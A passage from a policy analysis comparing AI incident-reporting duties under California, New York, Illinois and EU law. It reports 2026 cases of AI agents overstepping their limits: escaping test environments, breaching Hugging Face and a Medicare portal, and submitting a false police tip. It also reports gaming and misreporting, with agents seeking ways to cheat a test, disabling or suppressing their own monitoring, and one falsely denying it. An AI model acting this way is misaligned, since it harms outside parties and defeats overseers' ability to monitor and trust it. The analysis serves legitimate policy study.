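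Cal OES could also receive fewer reports than the act suggests, because it may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that follows the designated standard satisfies California's duty, even if that standard doesn't require it to report to California. Federal rules are still being developed. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

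### Serious incidents in Europe

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 73, which covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems.

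Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to one user can be enough, whereas in California an injury to a user counts only if it results from tampering with or theft of weights, a loss of control or a catastrophe. But the EU definition also requires that harm has already occurred, and its test for infrastructure is strict. The July outage at the water utility was serious but arguably not irreversible, because the pumps restarted after six hours.

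The Act sets no number of days for these reports. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds deadlines for the companies that sign it, which run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including cyberattacks and the copying of its weights
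- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

Companies have longer to report a death than a breach, presumably because a breach may still be under way and the authorities may be able to limit it. A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was responsible, even without proof. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains this threshold for infrastructure, and the code treats the other harms the same way.

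The five-day deadline covers cybersecurity breaches, which widens the duty considerably because a breach is not one of the four outcomes in the Act. A company that has not signed the code could argue that stolen weights are not a serious incident until someone uses them to cause harm.

European reports must also contain much more. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective action and the root cause. They must update the AI Office every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also look for incidents by following the news, research papers and incident databases, and by letting users and other outsiders report problems.

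The AI Office learns of near misses through incident reports only when a signatory is reporting a serious incident. The report must include any patterns from the signatory's monitoring that may be linked to the incident, such as data on near misses, and the Commission's reporting template has a question about them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident without changing its substance. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed keeping California's 15-day deadline, but Route Fifty reports that legislators won a 72-hour deadline that also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the reporting rules as amended that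 year.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What companies must report | Critical safety incidents | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incidents; signatories of the code also report serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Start of the deadline | Discovery | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement (code) |
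| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
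| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every 4 weeks, then a final report (code) |
| First annual summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | None under Article 55 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The 72-hour deadline gets reports to the state sooner, but it applies to the same narrow set of events. The reasonable-belief test may matter more than the number of hours, because a company can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion.

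The states also differ in who receives the reports. In Illinois, every report goes directly to the official who can sue. In New York, reports go to the financial regulator, which already supervises banks and insurers and must consider passing them to the Attorney General. A company that follows a designated federal standard must still send New York copies of its reports, so that the state doesn't lose them to a federal scheme.

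### Three events under the four laws

An example shows how the laws differ. Suppose a large developer operates in all three states, sells its models in Europe and has signed the European code. On 1 March 2027 it confirms that an outsider has copied a model's weights, but nobody has been harmed. It also learns that one of its agents entered another company's system and read customer files. The agent hid nothing from the developer.

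On the same day an engineer finds that a model running inside the company has altered its own activity log, hiding its search for a way to switch off the monitor. By 4 March the engineers have enough facts to show that the model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has materially increased. On 18 March a safety committee formally agrees.

| Event | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
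|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no injury | No report | No report | By 6 March |
| Agent enters an outside company's system | No report | No report | By 6 March |
| Model hides its actions from the monitor | By 19 March or 2 April | By 7 March | No report |

The state laws don't cover the theft because it has not led to an injury. Yet the thief can now run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a warning would be most useful before the thief does so. A company based in San Francisco would have to report the theft to the EU but not to California.

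The states do not require a report on the agent's break-in either, because it injured nobody, cost far less than $1 billion and did not involve deceiving the developer. The European deadline applies only if the breach counts as serious. If the agent had caused serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, the company would have to report by 3 March.

The altered log, by contrast, fits no European category, because the model has not caused any of the listed harms or attacked an outside system. In California, the deadline is 19 March if discovery means that the company has the facts, and 2 April if it means that the committee has reached its conclusion. No state deadline applies if the company decides that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and the states would probably never learn of that decision.

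### How quickly banks must report

Financial regulators expect much faster reports of computer failures. Since 2022, American banks have had 36 hours to notify their federal regulator after determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. California's 15-day deadline is ten times as long. The bank rule covers incidents that have materially disrupted a bank's operations or are reasonably likely to, so a bank that finds its payment system compromised may have to tell its regulator before any customer notices a problem.

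The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, sets even shorter deadlines. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one about a month later. Minor incidents count together as a major one if they recur within six months, appear to have the same cause and jointly reach the threshold. Under a similar rule, repeated escapes by AI agents could become reportable even if each one did little damage.

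A first notice under the American bank rule can be a brief phone call or email. This works partly because the regulator already knows the bank, including which systems matter most and whom to call back. Cal OES would receive a similarly brief notice about a company it may never have visited. Shortening California's deadline would therefore help less than a short deadline does with banks, unless Cal OES could also ask questions and understand the answers.

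### Should companies report near misses?

The case for a lower threshold is that a near miss can expose the same weakness as a disaster while there is still time to fix it. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the events most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of AI risk. They suggest including unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security measures. Companies would also have to report stolen model weights and loss of control, even when no harm follows. They argue that reporting a wider range of events would not burden companies much, because current reports require so little detail.

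American aviation has collected reports of this kind since 1976. NASA receives confidential accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes identifying details before sharing them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person involved reported it promptly. It is easier to be candid with NASA because it has no power to punish anyone. AI companies would be less willing to report if their reports went straight to an official who could sue them, as they do in Illinois. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot can report without an employer's approval, while AI incident reports come from the company.

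One objection to low thresholds is that they would produce too many reports. Companies run large numbers of agents, and automated monitors may flag many harmless oddities for every real escape. A small office could miss the serious reports among the trivial ones, much as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors failed to see which of their many findings could bring the bank down. Singer and colleagues list triage, or how officials sort reports by urgency, among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. California must decide this even with its current high threshold, because it also accepts reports from the public.

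Companies may also become more guarded about what they write down, as Michael Celone and colleagues argue in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026). An analysis of an incident's cause helps engineers fix the system, but it also gives people suing the company evidence that the design was defective. Celone and colleagues conclude that companies produce too little formal knowledge about incidents, which leaves even their own boards poorly informed. A wider reporting duty could make this worse if companies responded by keeping investigations informal. Some might instead report every trivial event so that nobody could accuse them of hiding anything.

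SB 53 offers only limited reassurance on this point. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, but a court can still order a company to hand over its own files. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether that principle will hold in practice.

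A report could also leak, and it might describe a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of the first notice, but it does not justify failing to tell the authority about the breach.

These objections are stronger against requiring a full, immediate report of every near miss than against lowering the threshold at all. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple early notice, followed by more detail, where a full report would hinder containment of the incident. They also suggest periodic reporting and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. A company could then promptly notify the authority of stolen weights or a break-in, and send a quarterly count of blocked escape attempts with a description of the most instructive ones. The law would also need to require a minimum level of monitoring, because otherwise a company could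 report fewer near misses by looking for fewer.

### The missing duty to investigate

Even after a prompt report, the authority may be unable to find out what went wrong. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. SB 53 requires companies to keep information for five years only if they have redacted it from published documents. It does not mention the records investigators would need after an incident, such as the agent's instructions and actions, the exact model version and the monitor's alerts.

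Without those records, the authority could not answer many of the questions that Arnold and Llerena want companies to address, such as how hard it was for the model to escape, whether its instructions pushed it towards the behaviour, how long the company took to notice, and whether similar events had happened before.

Suppose a company automatically deletes its agents' activity logs after 30 days. An agent causes an injury on 1 March, but the company does not learn that the agent was involved until 22 March. It deletes the 1 March logs on 31 March and files its report on 6 April, the last day California allows. The report is on time, but investigators may no longer be able to reconstruct what the agent did.

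Other duties only partly solve the problem. A large developer must describe in its framework how it responds to critical safety incidents, and it must follow that description. If it promises to preserve logs and investigate the cause, the Attorney General can enforce that promise, but the company may promise much less. American courts also expect companies to preserve evidence once they anticipate a lawsuit, but a near miss with no victim may give them no reason to anticipate one.

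Signatories of the European code must analyse the root cause of incidents and keep their incident documentation for at least five years. According to act legal, the Commission reasons that the warning signs of a serious incident are often scattered and easily lost by the time a provider learns of it, so providers need to track and document them beforehand. DORA likewise requires financial firms to record all technology-related incidents, including those too small to report, and to identify and address their causes.

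New York could move closer to this model without passing another law. The RAISE Act allows the office it creates to consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information", which could include the findings of an investigation. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. The auditors will check compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency, but the law does not direct them to investigate individual incidents.

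## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about the reporting duties

About six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to contain them. California concluded that the break-in fell below the act's reporting threshold. The public still heard about it within days, largely because Hugging Face noticed it. Other incidents from the same summer took months to become public.

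### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed in November. The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the test, writes Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

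Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to Benzinga's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI Over ‘Rogue AI’ Hack* (2026). The company knew that an autonomous agent had reached internal datasets and credentials, and it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own.

It is less clear when OpenAI found out. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said in its July announcement that its own security team had discovered the models' anomalous activity. In the lawsuit, the California Attorney General's Office writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Both accounts could be true if the security team saw something odd without realising that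 agents had left the test environment, or if it searched its own systems only after the call. SB 53's 15 days run from discovery, so if the break-in had been reportable, OpenAI and the state could have disagreed about the deadline.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a breakout that went on for months before the attack. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The complaint's opening pages leave open which happened, and OpenAI could have chosen to report the signs only if it had noticed them. OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

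### Why SB 53 did not apply

The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported on 9 September in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, but the act's loss-of-control category also requires a death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face compromised data. The attack was also too small to count as a catastrophe under the act.

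The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena thought its condition on catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, but the deception requirement is also an obstacle, because a model can escape through a security flaw without misleading anyone at the company. The act's exclusion for tests would probably have made no difference, since it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability.

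California law therefore did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the company did so anyway. Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed similar breakouts days later. Constantin reports that none of these events triggered SB 53.

### What the attorneys general did instead

State officials then began to investigate under consumer protection and data privacy laws rather than AI laws. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve all relevant documents and data, protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show they were safe. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, lists the signatories, which do not include California, New York or Illinois, the three states with laws on AI incident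 reports.

The demand to preserve documents partly made up for the lack of such a duty in SB 53. But the letter arrived at least ten days after OpenAI's announcement and even longer after the attack, which may have been too late to save some logs. The coalition also had only an outsider's view of events. Pennsylvania's announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, when OpenAI had been testing it internally. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena of its own.

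California had an unusual connection with OpenAI because its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had helped clear the company's corporate restructuring in 2025. He also signed a binding agreement that committed OpenAI to security measures, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The quotation gives no date and does not make clear whether OpenAI or his office made the first contact.

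Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September and served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI announced that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). It sent them where its models had bypassed an organisation's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise negatively affected a website or service.

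During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had made public and more than outside researchers had found. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading because they measure different things, and one escape could affect several organisations or none. Still, they give some idea of how much had happened without a report to the state.

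The California Attorney General's Office says it received little beyond that number. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Even by the state's account, OpenAI had less than seven weeks to respond to the September subpoena before the state sued, which isn't long for a dispute over documents. Bank examiners, by contrast, can require a bank to hand over records without first issuing a subpoena.

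### The lawsuit of 16 November

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He accuses it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code, which allows the state to act against a public nuisance, roughly a harm or danger to a whole community. Barmann (2026) describes the same two grounds in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

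The complaint does not name SB 53 in its caption or rely on it in its opening paragraphs. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Two allegations are close to duties in SB 53. The state says OpenAI made misleading statements about its safeguards, and SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state also says OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework. But to use either duty, Bonta would have to tie the conduct to catastrophic risk or to a particular promise in the framework.

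The older laws also offer remedies that suit the case better. SB 53 provides for penalties, but Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

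OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the break-in the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his point that the problem is common, but they do not settle whether OpenAI described its own safeguards truthfully, which is a large part of the case. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

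The suit shows that California can act against a developer when SB 53 does not apply. But Bonta opened his investigation after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the main facts public, and neither of the laws in the caption requires a company to report an incident. If the agents had chosen a target that did not notice them, his office might not have learned of the incident.

### Medicare and the Philadelphia police

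In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach was public by 2 October, when Duball listed it alongside unauthorised access to American government websites.

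It is unclear how much of that delay passed before OpenAI itself knew. Many of the incidents it has published happened in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in but became public only afterwards. OpenAI may have found them by searching its old records once it knew what to look for, or it may have seen some of them at the time and thought them too small to mention. Either way, SB 53 would not have required a report to California, because the breach injured nobody.

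Anthropic published its own review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. It found that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

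In one incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, but that also meant the police had no reason to ask where it came from.

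No sensible definition of a serious incident would include one piece of spam. The two months Anthropic took to notice that a model had written to the police are more worrying than the tip itself, since Anthropic was running the model itself and could in principle have read everything it did. A more harmful action that drew as little attention might go unnoticed for as long. A supervisor that received only reports of serious harm would never see this evidence about the company's monitoring.

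### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agent was too determined to finish its task, but had no satisfying explanation. Boone, writing about the lawsuit, dates a similar disclosure to early October and adds that the agents were in use inside the company and could suppress alerts as well as disable monitoring.

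Of all the incidents, this one comes closest to SB 53's category on deceiving the developer, though two of the category's conditions remain in doubt. The agents acted against OpenAI's own monitoring during ordinary internal work, so the exclusion for evaluations does not seem to apply.

The act covers a model that uses deceptive techniques in order to subvert controls or monitoring. An agent that openly changes a setting because it believes it has permission weakens the monitoring without deceiving anyone. The agent that lied is harder to classify, because it lied after it had weakened the monitor. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the deception played no part in weakening the monitor, while the state could reply that the denial helped to keep it weak. Suppressing alerts might also count as deception, since alerts are meant to inform the company.

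The episode must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lack of an explanation could support either side. If the agent was only over-persistent, the company might conclude that the risk had hardly changed. But a developer relies on its monitors to catch every kind of dangerous behaviour, so a model that disables them and lies about it has weakened protection against risks far beyond its task.

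On the public facts, the case in which the agent lied arguably fits, and the other probably does not. A cautious company would report both, since the report can be so short that it would take little effort. But OpenAI itself first decides whether to report, and if it decided not to, the act would not require it to tell Cal OES that it had considered doing so. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois would help somewhat, because a company could not wait for a complete explanation of the model's behaviour before reporting.

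### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) attributes this to Euronews. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

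European law covers more of these events than SB 53 does. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt. If the attack on Hugging Face qualified, the deadline would have passed by 26 July, because OpenAI had confirmed its models' involvement by 21 July. The false police tip would probably not qualify, because the model does not appear to have broken into any system.

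Some lawyers argue, however, that the AI Act exempts this kind of testing as research. The act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company places it on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release. On that reading, OpenAI had no European duty to report what its unreleased model did, even though the damage occurred outside the company.

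The argument is weaker for models already on sale, because a company can hardly say that it was testing them before release. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on the market for months when it wrote to the police. OpenAI distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the "pre-release" model in the same attack, which suggests that Sol was already available too. The act also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but its drafters seem to have had planned trials in mind, so it isn't clear that a test becomes a real-world one when the model escapes. At least one duty can start before release, because a provider that knows a model will meet the computation threshold must notify the Commission.

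If the exemption does cover unreleased models, the reporting duty would be weakest at the stage when models may be most dangerous. Developers test their most capable models before release, sometimes after removing safeguards, as OpenAI did in July. The argument for the exemption is that ordinary research would become slow and legally risky if every failed experiment could lead to a report. Limiting the duty to events that affect someone outside the company would avoid most of that problem.

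### What OpenAI and Senator Wiener wanted to change

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California for a duty of roughly this kind. It called for SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the act.

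The word "could" in the definition would bring in some near misses. In the invented water utility case, the definition would probably cover the agent that obtained a password in May but never used it. It would probably also cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the Medicare breach if the agent could have reached confidential records. But the definition is confined to one type of harm, so it leaves out the police tip, which compromised no secrets, and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, which harmed only OpenAI. The separately requested cybersecurity requirements might make the monitoring failures less likely, but the state would not necessarily learn of them.

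The proposal puts more weight on the duty to monitor than on the duty to report. This makes some sense, since a company can't report what it has not seen. But the state would learn nothing from better monitoring unless the company also had to report what it found.

OpenAI's motives attracted some suspicion. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that a large company may already have the systems and money to absorb the cost of such rules, while its competitors may not. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it had an interest in rivals bearing the same expense. That interest is a reason to examine the proposal's details, but the rules could benefit OpenAI and still be good policy.

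State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought the problem came from the choice of law. He told Pho that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, and signing the narrower SB 53. SB 1047 would have required reports even when nobody was injured. Its final text gave developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including through a model acting on its own or a critical failure of the developer's controls.

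Wiener's claim is plausible for the Hugging Face break-in, in which both of those things seem to have happened. It isn't certain, because OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the incident made a critical harm more likely, and SB 1047 defined critical harm in terms of mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have argued that an attack on one company's datasets didn't show an increased risk of harm on that scale. The larger difference is that SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to make that judgement within three days, and a wrong answer could have had legal consequences.

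### Three causes of delay

The table gives the dates for the four cases. "Authority" means any public body, including one that was itself the victim.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When an authority knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | Attorney General involved "since the start", by his account | 16 July (the intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
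| Medicare portal | June | By September | September | By 2 October |
| False police tip | July | About two months later | About two months later, from Anthropic | 9 October |
| Weakened monitoring | Shortly before the disclosure | By October | Not known | October |

In some of these cases, the company did not notice the incident. According to the state, this happened with the attack on Hugging Face, and it explains at least part of Anthropic's two-month delay over the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the time before discovery. Outsiders can sometimes detect incidents that the company missed, as Hugging Face did, but even its technical staff, who could reconstruct thousands of events, could not identify the model. The Philadelphia police received the false tip and did not know that an AI model had sent it. Only better monitoring,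 or an examiner who checks the monitoring, would reliably reveal such events sooner.

In other cases **the law did not require a report**. SB 53 did not require one for the Hugging Face, Medicare and police-tip incidents, and may not have required one for the weakened monitoring. This caused little delay in the best-known case. OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face did, well within the 15 days the act would have allowed, and its announcement probably contained more than the short statement Cal OES would have received. The act's narrow definition of a reportable incident matters more when no outside party makes the incident public. California learned of more than 80 losses of control only after it began investigating, and it still lacks the details of many of them. With a lower threshold, Cal OES would have received reports of at least some of these one at a time, and officials could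 have asked then whether they had a common cause.

It is also possible that **the company knew and told no one**. The Medicare breach is the most likely example, but the public dates do not prove it. A company can have decent reasons to wait, such as fixing a flaw before others can exploit it or confirming who the victim is. Those reasons might justify a few days' silence towards the public, but they are much weaker reasons for not telling the affected government in confidence. A legal duty to report would help in such cases, provided that someone could later discover that the company had violated it.

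The causes can also reinforce one another. A company with no duty to report minor escapes has less reason to search for them, and one that might be sued over what it finds has a reason not to look very hard. From outside, a failure to notice looks the same as a decision to stay silent, because in both cases months pass before the company announces anything. Telling them apart requires internal messages and monitoring records, and OpenAI's dispute with California is partly about access to such material. SB 53 requires a report to give the date of the incident, but not the date when an employee or an automated monitor first picked up signs of it. Requiring both dates would be a modest change, and it would help Cal OES see whether a company needed better monitors or a stronger reason to report.

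## What published and confidential reports tell the supervisor

The state receives an incident report only when something has gone wrong and the company has noticed. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe their safety work routinely, in three documents: the safety framework, the transparency report and the internal-use summary. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets the rules for all three. The company writes each document, and no official has to approve them before the company releases a model.

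### The safety framework and the transparency report

A large developer's safety framework is its standing policy on catastrophic risk. The developer must publish it on its website, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification. Some of the framework's ten required topics affect what outsiders can check later. For example, the developer must explain how it uses outside assessors and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight during internal use.

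But SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" these topics, and a vague description would probably count. Because the act penalises a company for breaking its own framework, a vaguer promise also carries less risk of a penalty. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the act.

A company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. All frontier developers must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments required by their framework, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and what else they did to follow the framework. They may put all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies often publish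 with a new model.

Anyone can read both documents, but companies may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it. The act doesn't require the company to send the unredacted versions to Cal OES or the Attorney General.

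### The internal-use summary

The internal-use summary is the only regular report California receives on unreleased models. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and those models can already do damage. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so OpenAI did not yet have to publish a transparency report on it.

A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives Cal OES in writing. Because the requirement covers "any" assessment, a company that made none in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise. It would break the law only if its framework had committed it to making one.

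The summary could give an early warning. Most of the cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI later published dated from May or June. On a quarterly schedule, a summary sent at the start of July could have included them two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, if OpenAI had noticed them in time and considered them relevant to catastrophic risk. The public can't find out whether a summary included them, because the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

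Within the state government, Cal OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. The act's provisions on reviewing incident reports, sharing them with other officials and summarising them each year do not mention these summaries. A summary describing a worrying trend could therefore stay with a few people at the emergency agency, and the Attorney General might never see it.

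Legislators chose this secrecy late in the process, when they dropped the internal-use assessments from what companies had to make public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A decent argument for the change is that a company can be franker in private about how its models evade monitoring, and that a public account might help someone exploit the weakness. But the public benefits from that frankness only if the person who reads the summary understands it and can ask questions.

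### False, late and missing statements

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. The ban extends beyond the three documents, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

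Both halves of that exemption would matter to the invented company with the broken monitor. The company honestly believed that the monitor read everything its agents did, so it acted in good faith. But if it had not tested the monitor since the March software update, a court might find that belief unreasonable. The ban's most useful effect may be that it gives the company a legal reason to test a safeguard before vouching for it.

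Under section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, a large developer can be penalized for making a false statement, for a missing or inadequate document, or for breaching its own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly committee. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on false statements, but the act sets no penalty for them.

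Outsiders can easily spot a late transparency report, because the model is on sale and the report hasn't been published. Only Cal OES can notice that an internal-use summary is late, and to do so it has to keep track of the schedule each company chose.

The ban might also make companies say less about catastrophic risk. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online guide to the act, one reader argued that companies will avoid the subject if any statement might later count as misleading. Another replied that they can't avoid it, because the act requires them to publish frameworks and risk assessments. Both are partly right. A company must include its risk assessments in a transparency report, but its chief executive can decline to discuss them in an interview.

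### What the AI Office receives

The EU AI Act gives the supervisor more detail. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation on each model, covering its design, training data, computing power and testing. For models with systemic risk, providers must add a detailed account of their evaluations and the results. The AI Office can see this documentation on request.

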